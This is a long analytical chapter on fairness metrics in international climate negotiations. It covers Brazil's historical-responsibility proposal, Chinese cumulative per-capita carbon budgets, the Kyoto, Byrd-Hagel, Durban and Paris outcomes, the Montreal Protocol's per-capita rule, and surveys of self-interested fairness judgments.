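When den Elzen and Schaeffer repeated their calculations for the Annex I countries alone, the results barely changed, except for the former Soviet Union. These countries had industrialised in broadly similar ways, so the choice of gases or model affected them all alike. Brazil had designed its measure for this group. The measure became popular for comparing rich countries with poor ones, but that comparison has large uncertainties.

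### What the negotiators did with it

The parties left Brazil's sharing rule out of the Kyoto Protocol and instead agreed on a percentage target for each Annex I country. Together, the targets came to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. *The Brazilian Proposal evaluated* (Berk and den Elzen, 1998) explains why the proposal continued to be studied. Many developing countries liked it because it counted past emissions, while others saw it as a basis for giving developing countries commitments too, so both groups could vote to refer it to the convention's scientific advisers.

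The fund entered the protocol in a changed form. *A Brazilian Proposal*, Qaiyum's October 1998 article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, describes how a group of negotiators from the United States, Japan, Brazil, China and elsewhere redrafted it in Kyoto as the Clean Development Mechanism. Under the mechanism, a government or company from an Annex I country pays for a project that reduces emissions in a developing country, and the reduction counts toward the Annex I country's own target. Brazil had wanted to charge rich countries for missing their targets, but the mechanism gave those countries a cheaper way to meet them. A former Indian environment minister complained that it would "allow the North to gain credit for investing in developing countries", and South Africa pointed out that nobody had limited how much of its target a country could meet abroad. Latin American and small island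 states supported the change, and the United States pressed for it.

This may have been a better deal for developing countries than it looks, although Qaiyum sees it as a perversion of Brazil's idea. Brazil had noted that its fund would receive nothing as long as the Annex I countries as a group stayed under their ceiling, because those with spare credits would sell them to the rest. The fund would also have depended on governments paying a fine after they had already broken a promise.

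In June 1998 the convention's advisory bodies met in Bonn, and Brazil asked for a working group on the rest of its proposal. China endorsed it, on the ground that it brought out the "real" relative responsibility of the two groups of countries. It had good reason to. In the figures that Miguez and Oliveira reproduce, Brazil's method gave China about 3 per cent of the warming up to 1990. The European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia raised doubts about how Brazil had reconstructed past emissions, about the lack of data, and about an indicator that ignored the speed of warming. Greenpeace thought the method needed work too. (Qaiyum's article is the main record of these positions, and its sympathies are plainly with Brazil.)

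The doubts about data were fair, as the review later confirmed, but they were also convenient for heavy past emitters. If the disputed choices hardly change the results for Annex I, poor data was a weak reason to reject the rule for the purpose Brazil wrote it for. Heavy past emitters had a stronger motive to reject it because of how much the rule would have required of them.

Enthusiasm seems to have faded on all sides once the matter went to the scientists. The UNFCCC invited governments to submit information on the method for the 2001 review, and none did. The researchers carried on and, according to MATCH's *Modelling and assessment of contributions to climate change*, submitted their final report on 31 October 2007, ten years after Kyoto.

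Brazil revived the proposal in 2013, during the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and submitted the paper by Miguez and Oliveira to support it, but the attempt failed. Even the proposal's natural allies were lukewarm. ECO, the environmental campaigners' newsletter at the negotiations, welcomed the move as a way to start formal work on measuring fairness, but called responsibility only one of five things to measure, along with ambition, capability, and poor countries' needs for development and for adaptation.

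### Does the past create a debt?

The polluter-pays principle is easy to accept in everyday cases. Someone who spills paint on a neighbour's carpet, for example, should pay to have it cleaned. The philosopher Henry Shue gave a version for states in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). He argued that a country that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens until equality is restored. The climate case is harder because most of the people who burned coal in the nineteenth century did not know that it did this kind of harm, and everyone who burned it then has since died.

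Miguez and Oliveira respond to the argument that nobody can be blamed for emissions before about 1990 because nobody could have known the harm they did. They say this argument suited the developed countries, which could forget their past and keep their high emissions as a baseline. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. They also cite the convention, in which governments promised "due consideration" of countries' relative contributions to the greenhouse effect. This is useful in a negotiation because it holds governments to something they signed, but it doesn't explain why they should have signed it. And they claim more than they need to when they call the activities of the last two centuries "irresponsible", since a mill owner in 1850 was not irresponsible for not knowing atmospheric physics.

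Shue answers by separating paying from punishment. It would be wrong to punish the mill owner, but somebody has to bear the cost of what he did. American law on toxic waste sites works this way, and can make a company clean up waste that it dumped legally decades before. Critics find such laws unfair because they apply retroactively, but excusing the emitter doesn't remove the cost. It falls instead on people in Bangladesh or Mali, whose ancestors were just as ignorant and who got much less out of the coal.

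Ignorance also matters less if the claim is about shares instead of damage. Suppose two hikers set out with ten litres of water, expecting to refill at a spring. One drinks six litres on the way, and then they find the spring dry. He has done nothing wrong, but he would have trouble arguing that they should split the last four litres equally, let alone that he should get more because he is used to drinking more. The economist Eric Neumayer relied partly on this kind of equality when he defended counting past emissions in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2000). But his argument supports a different formula from Brazil's, because equal shares for everyone over time depend on population, which Brazil had deliberately left out.

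The hiker example also assumes that the man who drank the water is the one now asking for more, but earlier generations emitted much of the carbon. One reply is that the parties to a treaty are states, which outlive their citizens. Britain, for example, paid off the last of its First World War bonds in 2015, with taxes from people who had no part in issuing them. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein reject this reasoning in *Climate Change Justice* (2008). They think it wrong to treat a nation as a single wrongdoer when many of those who would pay have emitted little themselves or belong to families that arrived recently. The comparison with bonds is also imperfect, because a government that sells a bond knows it is creating a debt, and early emitters did not. Still, few people think a country may drop all its obligations whenever a generation dies, and a treaty that divided burdens among individuals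 would be far harder to run.

Another reply is that people alive today still benefit from past emissions. Shue argues that people in rich countries enjoy the roads, universities and capital that earlier industry paid for, and so cannot disown the harm it caused. Simon Caney, in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), objects that this replaces the principle that polluters should pay with a different one, since benefiting from pollution is not the same as polluting. He also argues that without the industrial revolution, different people would have met and had different children, so today's Europeans would not exist and can't be said to be better off because of it.

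The stranger point will persuade few people outside philosophy, but the simpler one, that benefits don't follow emissions very closely, has practical consequences. Soviet heavy industry burned a great deal of coal and left Ukraine much poorer than Switzerland, which burned far less. If countries should pay because they benefited from emissions, officials should look at how rich each country is now, and they hardly need Brazil's model.

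Benefits also cross borders, since a country that industrialises late can use turbines, vaccines and solar cells that others spent a century developing. It will therefore probably cause less warming in reaching a given income than the countries that industrialised first, which could claim some credit against their past emissions. Shue replies that poor countries have mostly had to pay for what they received. This is true of machines and patented medicines, but less true of scientific knowledge and expired patents, which are free to anyone able to use them. The claim to some credit seems sound, but it is hard to see how to calculate it, and the early industrialisers kept much of the gain for themselves.

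Caney himself proposes that people who have emitted since the danger became widely known should pay for those emissions, and that the best-off should cover the rest, including the emissions of people who have died or did not know of the danger. Under this proposal, the wealthy would pay for emissions from before the start year because they are wealthy. Starting the count in 1990 would therefore not achieve what governments that favor that year usually hope for, which is to exclude all earlier emissions.

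Of these arguments, only those based on wealth give a reason to exempt poor countries. Brazil's measure contains no such exemption; its draft exempted developing countries because the Berlin decision had already done so. Den Elzen and colleagues found that applying the measure worldwide would require every country to start contributing at once, whatever its level of development. They suggested a threshold at the world average of emissions per head, as in common but differentiated convergence. The choice of threshold can easily matter more than past emissions. In *Differentiating future commitments on the basis of countries*, the income threshold at which developing countries had to join affected the cuts required of Annex I more than the rule for sharing cuts did.

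## How did China combine population and past emissions into a national entitlement?

In the years around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, researchers at three Chinese institutions combined Brazil's method of adding up past emissions with India's method of counting by population. A claim based on present emissions per head would soon have stopped helping China. *Control of atmospheric CO2 concentration by 2050* (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2009) put the country's 2005 emissions at about 4.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head, which was already close to the world average, and its total emissions were growing by almost 6 per cent a year. But when Ding, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues added up each year's emissions per head since 1900, they got 89 tonnes for China, 292 for the world and 1,716 for the United States.

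### An overdraft and a surplus

The researchers all used some form of the cumulative per-capita entitlement, the rule that left Arland in debt. A country gets its population share of the whole budget, past and future, minus what it has already emitted. Suppose country A has 100 million people and has emitted 30 units, while country B has 300 million people and has emitted 10. Their climate target allows the two countries another 40 units in total. The whole budget is 30 + 10 + 40 = 80 units. A has a quarter of the people, so it is entitled to 20 units and has exceeded its share by 10. B is entitled to 60 units, has emitted 10 and may still emit 50.

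Like Besia, B is entitled to more than the 40 units that are left, and A will hardly stop emitting overnight. The Chinese researchers proposed to solve both problems through trade. Slides from Durban in December 2011, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Development Research Center of the State Council's *Equitable access to sustainable development* (2011), give the rule for each country's account:

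balance = entitlement − actual emissions + units obtained from other countries

Each country must clear its account by the end year. If A needs another 12 units while it replaces its power stations, it must obtain 22 from B, of which 10 cover its overdraft and 12 cover the new emissions. B gives up 22 of its 50 units and emits the other 28, so the two countries together emit exactly 40. If a unit is a billion tonnes and the price is $20 a tonne, A pays B $440 billion.

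Under contraction and convergence, A would have paid nothing for its past emissions. The Chinese scheme charges A for them but does not require emissions per head to become equal by any date, so A may keep emitting more than B for as long as it can afford to pay.

### Three versions of the budget

Pan Jiahua and Chen Ying, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), had been working toward such a scheme since 2002. *Balancing the carbon budget*, by Pan, Chen and Li, describes how CASS researchers took it to the climate talks in Poznań, a year before Copenhagen. In *Towards a global climate regime*, Pan and Chen assumed that world emissions would peak in 2015 and fall to half their 2005 level by 2050. This allowed 2.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year from 1900 to 2050. They multiplied that by each country's population in a base year, then adjusted the result for climate,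 geography and natural resources. These adjustments could lower a country's budget by 20 per cent or raise it by 78 per cent.

The adjustments address the objection that Canadians need more heating than other people. They also enlarge the budgets of countries with unusually dirty energy supplies, such as China and South Africa, which reintroduces a little grandfathering. For China the adjustments nearly cancelled out, reducing its budget from 458.8 to 452.2 billion tonnes. China had already emitted 88.7 billion, so it had about 364 billion left.

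Ding and colleagues calculated a global emissions budget from a proposed limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide of 470 parts per million in 2050, compared with about 380 in 2005. That increase would add 191 billion tonnes of carbon to the air. Oceans and land were absorbing 54 per cent of emissions, so people could emit 416 billion tonnes of carbon in total. Subtracting 67.5 billion for forest clearing and other changes in land use left 348 billion tonnes of carbon, or 1,278 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, for fossil fuels between 2006 and 2050.

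The calculation set each country's entitlement for each year since 1900 by multiplying the world's average emissions per head by the country's population that year. For future years, it held populations at their 2005 level and allowed 4.36 tonnes per person a year. By this measure, the United States had used up its entire entitlement for 1900 to 2050 by 1963, and Britain by 1957. China had to slow the growth of its emissions to stay within its entitlement, while India's emissions could keep growing at their recent rate.

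The third institution was the Development Research Center of the State Council (DRC), which advises China's cabinet. Its project team set out the idea in *Greenhouse gas emissions reduction* (2016), which first appeared in 2009. The team then merged its scheme with CASS's for a report by experts from Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate together as the BASIC group. That report, *Equitable access to sustainable development* (Winkler, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2011), gives the agreed common figures: 965 billion tonnes emitted from 1850 to 1999, another 1,440 billion available from 2000 to 2049, and populations fixed at their 2000 levels.

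The allotments below are what each country may still emit, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Proposal | Whole period | Whole budget | Population | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Chen | 1900–2050 | 2,280† | Base year, with adjustments | 364 | 368† | −210† |
| Ding and colleagues | 1900–2050 | 2,360 | Yearly until 2005, then frozen | 403 | 364 | −199 |
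| CASS and DRC, in the BASIC report | 1850–2049 | 2,405 | Frozen at 2000 | 427 | 388 | −170† |

(Figures marked † are estimates from each proposal's rule, without Pan and Chen's adjustments, using Ding and colleagues' records of past emissions. The last one leaves out American emissions before 1900, which would lower it slightly. The BASIC report gives no separate figure for the United States, but puts the Annex I countries together at −239.)

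The three versions agree closely. Much of the difference between China's figures of 403 and 427 arises because Ding and colleagues start the future period later. Under both figures, China would get about 30 per cent of the world's remaining budget, though it has about a fifth of the world's people.

The BASIC experts did not all use the same method. Indian researchers used almost the same one as the Chinese and got almost the same allotments. For Brazil, Miguez and Oliveira defended the 1997 proposal, which they used only to measure the past. The South African team also counted each country's wealth and level of development, and it measured effort against projected emissions. Its method gave India 236 billion tonnes instead of 388, but it gave South Africa, which burns a lot of coal, 29 billion instead of 7. Winkler and colleagues suggested a "formula-plus", under which developing countries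 with much of their share left would help those that had nearly used theirs up.

### Why put the two claims together?

Pan and Chen regard emission rights as a human right, because people need energy to survive and develop. They therefore argue that these rights must be equal between individuals, not nations. They also argue that equality must cover past as well as future emissions, because emissions accompanied the growth of today's wealth. This resembles the argument about the two hikers sharing their water, which doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong.

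The DRC reached the same formula from the economics of pollution. Every country's emissions harm every other country. The DRC's researchers reasoned that if all countries emit the same amount per head, these harms cancel out and no country owes another compensation. A country that emits more than the average per head imposes a net harm on those that emit less and takes up room they could have used for their own emissions, so it should compensate them. A polluter-pays rule therefore has to take population into account, and because the gas stays in the air, it has to cover past years too.

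The cancelling works only if a tonne of carbon dioxide harms everyone about equally. Bangladesh and Canada could have the same emissions per head for two centuries, and rising seas would still do far more damage in Bangladesh. On the DRC's premise that countries should pay for the harm they do, Canada would then owe Bangladesh something, but the formula gives a balance of zero. Pan and Chen's argument avoids this difficulty because it is about shares of a resource. But like India's, it uses national averages. Climate Action Network's *Basic Climate Equity* praised the BASIC report but criticized it for almost ignoring inequality within countries.

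The allotments also can't all be used. Winkler and colleagues give the non-Annex I countries together 1,675 billion tonnes out of a world total of 1,440 billion. Even if the Annex I countries had stopped emitting at once, the others could not have used their full allotment. The entitlement is therefore partly a claim to money and technology. The Chinese team calculated that, at $20 a tonne and counting emissions from 1900, the Annex I countries owed a single payment of about $8 trillion. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year by 2020.

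Pan and Chen expected transfers of 455.7 billion tonnes, partly to cover the rich countries' past and partly to let them meet basic needs in future. At their price of $13 a tonne this comes to about $5.9 trillion. (The published article has $59 trillion, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

### The years and the budget

The start year matters most to the countries in debt. When Winkler and colleagues moved it from 1850 to 1970, China's allotment under the Chinese method fell from 427 to 363 billion tonnes and India's from 388 to 333. The Annex I countries went from a debt of 239 billion tonnes to a surplus of 9 billion, which was so small that they would still have had to stop emitting almost at once.

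Ding and colleagues chose 1900 as the starting year because earlier data were poor and because atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen only about 19 parts per million by then. They conceded that asking for a later start would not be unreasonable, since developing countries had benefited from technology that rich countries created.

The population figures get less attention but can matter just as much. China's share of world population has long been falling, so older figures give it a larger entitlement. Under Ding and colleagues' method, its share of the entitlements is 24 per cent for the first half of the twentieth century and 20 per cent for the years after 2005. Using 2005 populations throughout would have reduced China's entitlement by about 21 billion tonnes. If the BASIC experts froze populations today instead of in 2000, China's share would drop from about 21 to 17 per cent. That would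 reduce its entitlement by some 90 billion tonnes, more than the move from 1850 to 1970 did. India would gain slightly.

The early freeze leaves out everyone born after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with a right that belongs to each person. A defender could reply that China deserves credit for limiting births. Ding and colleagues nearly made this argument when they predicted that Western critics of China's birth policy would soon see that controlling emissions implied controlling population. Pan and Chen also listed slower population growth among the ways to limit warming.

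The size of the global budget is also a choice, and a larger budget favours populous countries. By the estimates Winkler and colleagues used, the world had a 50% chance of staying below 2 degrees of warming if it emitted 1,440 billion tonnes, and about a 75% chance if it emitted 1,000 billion. The smaller budget would cut China's entitlement by about 92 billion tonnes and that of the United States by about 20 billion, because each country loses its population share of the difference. Ding and colleagues did not tie their limit of 470 parts per million to any temperature. They thought scientists could not yet determine how much warming a given concentration would cause, and argued that a stricter limit would be unrealistic while developing countries still depended on coal and oil.

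### Scholars, ministers and a dissenter

None of these allotments was a Chinese government proposal, although the DRC works for the cabinet, and CASS and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are state institutions. Winkler and colleagues stated that they wrote only as researchers and did not represent their governments. *BASIC Meeting of Experts* (2010), a summary of an earlier meeting in Tianjin, had said the same of the BASIC experts. The DRC's abstract of the joint report, in China Daily's *Equitable Access to Sustainable Development* (2013), offers the report to governments as a reference for their negotiating strategies.

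The ministers of the four countries did adopt the principle. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2010, they declared that governments had to agree on a fair way to share the burden before setting any global goal for cutting emissions. In Tianjin that October, they made "equitable access to sustainable development" a condition for such a goal, and said that it had to take account of rich countries' historical responsibility and poor countries' need for space and time to develop. They also asked the experts for the joint report. The ministers did not specify a formula, start year or tonnage in these statements.

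Later official texts follow the same pattern. In a submission to the UN's review of progress under the Paris Agreement, China (2022) cited a finding by the UN's climate scientists that 58 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions between 1850 and 2019 came before 1990. China used this history to support a general claim about who should lead. It did not propose a cumulative entitlement for itself, which would have meant accepting a fixed ceiling.

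China's researchers knew that this ceiling might constrain the country's own emissions. Pan and Chen wrote that their scheme had "no special advantages for China". They calculated that China would use its entire budget if its emissions peaked in 2030 at 55 per cent above the 2005 level and then fell to 45 per cent of the 2005 level by 2050. Ding and colleagues found that China would exceed its allotment by about 63 billion tonnes if its emissions per head reached Japan's level in 2035 and fell to France's by 2050. The Durban slides called China's emission space "obviously insufficient", because following Japan's path since 1967 would have nearly tripled China's emissions by 2049.

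These warnings are partly fair, because a ceiling at the world's average is much lower than any level the rich countries kept to while they industrialised. But each proposal would still have given China the largest or second-largest allotment in the world. The claim that China would have gained no special advantage therefore holds relative to what China might have wanted, but hardly relative to what other countries would have got.

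Some Chinese scholars wanted commitments from China sooner. The best known was Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who argued before Copenhagen that China should promise to cut its emissions. He thought this was in China's interest because it was a very large emitter and badly exposed to a warmer climate. He also proposed replacing the convention's two groups with several, based on the UN's human development index, which combines income, health and education. Countries would then take on heavier duties as they developed, whatever their past emissions. The budget proposals instead based China's obligations mainly on its population and its late start.

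Ding and colleagues also wanted large developing countries to make promises, including to limit their peak emissions per head and keep their total emissions within their allotment. But they rejected equal-looking percentage cuts. The G8 countries had suggested that the world should halve its emissions by 2050 while they cut theirs by 80 per cent. Ding and colleagues calculated that under this plan the G8 countries would still have emitted four times as much per head as the rest of the world between 1990 and 2050. They compared the plan to an unequal treaty, the Chinese term for the agreements that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. In a second paper, *On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues* (2009), Ding, Duan and colleagues tested seven international plans and found that all of them gave rich countries between 2.3 and 6.7 times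 the future emissions per head of poor ones.

### China's position today

These researchers based their case for China on figures that ended around 2005, and China's emissions have roughly doubled since. China now produces nearly a third of the world's greenhouse gases, according to Chatham House's *A new international order is forming. Will China make it ‘green’?* (2025). It has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so its emissions per head are almost twice the world average. They are also above the European Union's and about four times India's, since India has slightly more people and emits roughly a quarter as much.

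China still emits less per head than the United States. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put China's emissions per head at about half the American level shortly before the 2021 climate conference. The gap has narrowed since. Stern's *China's carbon emissions trend after the pandemic* reports that China's carbon emissions rose by 8 per cent between 2019 and 2023. American emissions fell somewhat over the same period.

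China's share of cumulative emissions is much smaller than its share of current emissions. As of 2020, the United States had emitted about 20 per cent of all carbon dioxide since 1850 and China 11 per cent, according to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Statesman's *The carbon budget crunch* puts the American share at about 25 per cent and the European Union's at 22 per cent. The two American figures may differ because estimates that leave out forest clearing usually give the United States a higher share. Five more years at close to a third of the world's emissions would have brought China's share to about 12 or 13 per cent. China has 17 per cent of the world's people, so its cumulative emissions per head are still only perhaps three-quarters of the world average. The American figure is about five or six times the average.

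The table shows whether each measure makes China look better than the country or group at the top of the column.

| Measure | United States | European Union | India | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions | No | No | No | – |
| Yearly emissions per head | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cumulative emissions | Yes | Depends on the data | No | – |
| Cumulative emissions per head | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

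Whether China's cumulative emissions exceed the European Union's depends on whether the EU total includes Britain and whether the data include forests. Brazil's formula, which ignores population, would now treat China as one of the largest contributors to warming. Only the cumulative per-capita measure groups China with most developing countries, and even by that measure India has a much stronger claim.

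China is also using up its entitlement quickly. Ding and colleagues gave it 403 billion tonnes for 2006 to 2050. It has since emitted roughly 200 billion and now emits about 12 billion a year, so the rest would last until the early 2040s at the present rate. In September 2025, President Xi Jinping announced a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Chatham House cites assessments that China would need to cut them by at least 30 per cent by then to be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. If carbon dioxide falls in line with the official target, China will have less than 90 billion tonnes left in 2036 and would have to bring its emissions almost to zero by 2050 to stay within its allotment. Its official date for carbon neutrality is 2060, so even under its own scholars' formula, which started from a generous budget, it would have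 to buy emission rights from countries such as India.

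## Did these metrics change what states agreed to?

No climate treaty divides emissions by India's, Brazil's or China's formula. Developing countries nevertheless avoided binding targets for more than twenty years, and governments still repeat their arguments in official texts. A negotiator might count it as a success if her country gets a lighter burden, if other governments accept the principle behind her claim, or if they adopt a formula that turns the principle into numbers. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a country can win an exemption simply because nobody expects poor countries to pay, and a government can safely sign a principle that has no numbers attached.

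### Exemption by list

Developing countries won their largest concession in the Berlin Mandate of 1995, when governments exempted them from new commitments in the coming protocol. The mandate's reasoning closely followed the convention's preamble, and it cited both per-capita emissions and historical responsibility as grounds for a lighter burden. But neither measure determined which countries were exempt. The exemption applied to countries not listed in Annex I, and that list mostly followed OECD membership in 1992.

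Assigning obligations by list can produce very different results from using a formula. *S. Res. 98*, a 1997 U.S. Senate resolution, put the number of countries outside Annex I at 129, including South Korea, which had joined the OECD the year before. Kuwait and Qatar were also exempt, although they emitted more per head than the United States. Ukraine was far poorer than South Korea, but it was in Annex I and took a target. A list also doesn't adjust as countries grow, so China's obligations under the Kyoto Protocol stayed the same when its emissions per head passed the world average soon after 2005. A fast-growing country gained more from staying off the list than it would have from any formula its scholars later proposed.

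Negotiators bargained over the targets for Annex I countries country by country, and the targets followed neither measure. The United States agreed to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below the 1990 level (Congressional Record, 1998). The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent and Japan 6 per cent, while Australia, with some of the highest emissions per head in the rich world, could emit 8 per cent more.

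It is hard to say how much the metrics contributed to the exemption. Developing countries negotiated as a bloc of about 130 in a process that needs consensus, and most of them were too poor to pay. An argument from poverty alone would have exempted much the same countries. The metrics probably mattered most for China and India, whose large total emissions made them obvious candidates for a target. Counting emissions per person or over time gave them grounds for the same exemption as poor countries with low total emissions, such as Mali.

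### The Senate's answer

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. Senators resolved that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. They called developing countries' exemption from new limits "environmentally flawed" and stressed how fast those countries' yearly emissions were growing.

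The resolution was non-binding (Congressional Record, 1997), but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the Clinton administration never submitted the Kyoto Protocol after signing it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India. Agarwal and Narain had used the same fact, that most people live in developing countries, to argue that those countries should have most of the allowances.

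The senators objected to exempting developing countries, but they did not ask for equal cuts. An equal per-capita scheme might have met their first condition, because it gives every country a ceiling, including countries far below it, and a ceiling with a date is arguably a scheduled commitment. The scheme would have failed the second condition because of the cost to the United States, which would have had to buy allowances on a huge scale.

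The list also protected very different countries as a single group. In a later Senate speech published by GovInfo, the speaker accused China of blocking "all forward movement" on developing countries' participation and urged the poorest countries to demand leadership from China, since warming would hit them hardest.

Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution also covered later climate agreements and influenced climate policy under Clinton, Bush and Obama. American negotiators therefore had good reason to insist that the next agreement include China and India. The exemption that developing countries won in Berlin lasted, but in a treaty that the United States, then the largest emitter, did not join.

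### From Durban to Paris

The phrase "equitable access to sustainable development", which the BASIC ministers had made a condition for any global goal, entered a UN decision in Cancún in December 2010. Governments agreed to work toward a goal for 2050 on that basis but did not define the phrase. A year later in Durban, Chinese researchers presented their rule for overdrafts and surpluses while ministers argued over whether the next treaty should mention equity at all.

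India had asked for equitable access to be a separate item on the Durban agenda, and its environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, held out for equity until the last night. The American envoy, Todd Stern, reportedly told other negotiators that if equity was in, the United States was out. The final decision launched talks on an agreement "applicable to all Parties", to be finished by 2015, and mentioned neither equity nor common but differentiated responsibilities. The new agreement would still come under the 1992 convention, so India could reasonably argue that the convention's principles applied without being restated. But India had lost the assurance it had in Berlin that a new agreement would bind only the countries on the list.

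The principle returned in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which governments are to carry out in line with equity and their common but differentiated responsibilities, "in the light of different national circumstances". The United States and China had agreed on that qualifying phrase in a joint announcement in November 2014. The agreement doesn't use the two lists from 1992. Each government chooses its own pledge, and the text says only that developed countries should keep taking the lead by cutting their total emissions, while developing countries should move toward such cuts over time.

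Developing countries thus kept a lighter burden, but this advantage was less secure than before. Governments now use the metrics to justify pledges they choose themselves. The accompanying decision invites each government to explain why its pledge is fair, and India's 2015 pledge cited its low emissions per head and its small share of past emissions. Nobody has the power to reject such an explanation, so a government can pick whichever measure suits it. Developed countries also secured an explicit limit on claims based on historical responsibility. They accepted an article on the damage that warming causes only with a statement that it gives no basis for "any liability or compensation".

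Biniaz finds it curious that the Byrd-Hagel resolution apparently played no part when the Senate and the first Trump administration considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement. One possible reason is that the agreement had removed the senators' main complaint, since China and India made pledges too and no country's emissions target was binding.

### A per-capita rule that states adopted

Governments put a per-capita number into one environmental treaty before the climate talks began. In the 1987 *Montreal Protocol*, they agreed to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and acknowledged that developing countries needed special provision. Under the original wording of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years "to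 meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay its consumption could grow, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per person.

The ceiling was generous for populous countries. It was about a quarter of what the average American used at the time, but China had more than four times as many people as the United States, so it could have used as much in total. China actually used a small fraction of that.

But the rule gave countries less than an equal share. When the delay ended, a country had to make its cuts from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country that had used 0.1 kilograms per person in those years started from 0.1. It could not claim the unused 0.2 kilograms later, and it had never been able to sell them, as Agarwal and Narain wanted India to do with its unused emissions.

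It is not entirely clear why negotiators accepted the number, but several features of the treaty made it easy to accept. Industrialised countries' cuts did not depend on how much developing countries used, whereas under a carbon budget any tonne allotted to India is unavailable to other countries. The allowance was also temporary, so nobody had to decide who owned the ozone layer. And the chemicals were a small part of any economy, made by a few companies that could develop and sell substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and no country could expect to replace them within ten years.

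The delay was not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties created a fund in London in 1990 to help pay for the change. The current version of UNEP's *Article 5* states that developing countries' compliance will depend on money and technology from developed countries. The parties also added a limit of 0.2 kilograms per person for a second group of chemicals.

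The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not use per-capita limits for the chemicals they controlled later. For HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, each developing country had to freeze its consumption in 2013 at its own average for 2009 and 2010, cut it by 35 per cent by 2020, and reach zero in 2030, apart from small allowances for uses such as servicing old equipment. For HFCs, the next generation, the starting level is a country's recent HFC consumption plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. Both rules are a delayed form of grandfathering, because they give more to developing countries that already used more. Countries can accept this more easily when all of them must cut to zero or close to it, because the advantage shrinks as use falls.

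### Which rules do people find fair?

Montreal suggests that a per-capita rule can succeed when it costs the other side little. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) tested the broader suspicion that people support whichever rule is cheapest for their own country. In 2004, the researchers wrote to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, of whom 230 took part, and asked how strongly the main negotiating parties would support each of four rules. They separately used an energy model to estimate what each rule would cost each party in 2020.

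The table gives the percentage of respondents who expected high or very high support.

| Rule | European Union | Developing countries (G77 and China) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per-capita share | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Equal percentage cuts (grandfathering) | 51 | 29 | 61 |
| Polluter pays, by emissions | 78 | 61 | 41 |
| Ability to pay | 56 | 66 | 30 |

For the European Union, the ranking matches the costs exactly. Lange and colleagues found that, for the EU, Russia and the United States, higher costs went with lower expected support, but they found no significant link for the developing countries. This may be because the group is mixed, or because respondents thought of present incomes while the model assumed rapid growth. American support for the ability-to-pay principle was also much lower than the model predicted, perhaps for the second reason.

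The polluter-pays principle can refer to rules with very different costs. Charging polluters by their current emissions was the cheapest rule for the European Union, but charging them by everything emitted since 1860 was one of the most expensive. A European minister who praises the principle therefore doesn't necessarily accept Brazil's version, which counts historical emissions.

People also judged motives by whose side they were on. Of the European respondents, 97 per cent thought self-interest played an important part in the developing countries' choice of rule, compared with 75 per cent of those from developing countries. About the EU's own choice, 52 per cent of Europeans said the same, against 71 per cent of respondents from developing countries. (The study measures how insiders saw each party's position, which may differ from the position itself. Very few of those insiders were American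 or Russian.)

Ordinary citizens show a similar pattern. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 909 Americans online and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities in late 2009, around the time of the Copenhagen conference. Respondents were asked to assume that the world had agreed to cut emissions by 60 per cent. They then chose four times between two options, each combining a rule for sharing the cost among countries with a yearly cost to their own household. The survey also showed them how much of the cost would fall on groups of similar countries. From these choices the researchers estimated how much more or less a household would pay for each rule than for the average of the four rules.

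| Rule for sharing the cost | Share paid by the US and similar countries | Americans' valuation | Share paid by China and similar countries | Chinese valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical emissions | 67% | −$9 | 18% | +$141 |
| Equal right to emit per person | 55% | −$22 | 38% | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | +$9 | 29% | +$90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | +$22 | 40% | −$154 |

Chinese respondents ranked the principles exactly in order of their cost to China, from lowest to highest. They disliked the equal right per person, the principle on which Pan and Chen had built their case, because under this version China's group would have paid more than a third of the bill. Americans departed from self-interest only at the bottom of their ranking, where they placed equal rights below the historical rule, even though the historical rule would have cost them more. Both groups ranked income second,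 which Carlsson and colleagues saw as a faint hope for compromise.

The Chinese respondents also cared far more about which rule was chosen. The gap between their best and worst rules was about $300 a year, or 2 per cent of household income, compared with $44 for the Americans. In a companion study of the same people, Chinese households were willing to pay only about $100 a year for the 60 per cent cut. Americans with a university degree favoured the rule that was cheapest for their country more strongly than other Americans did, so education didn't bring the two countries closer.

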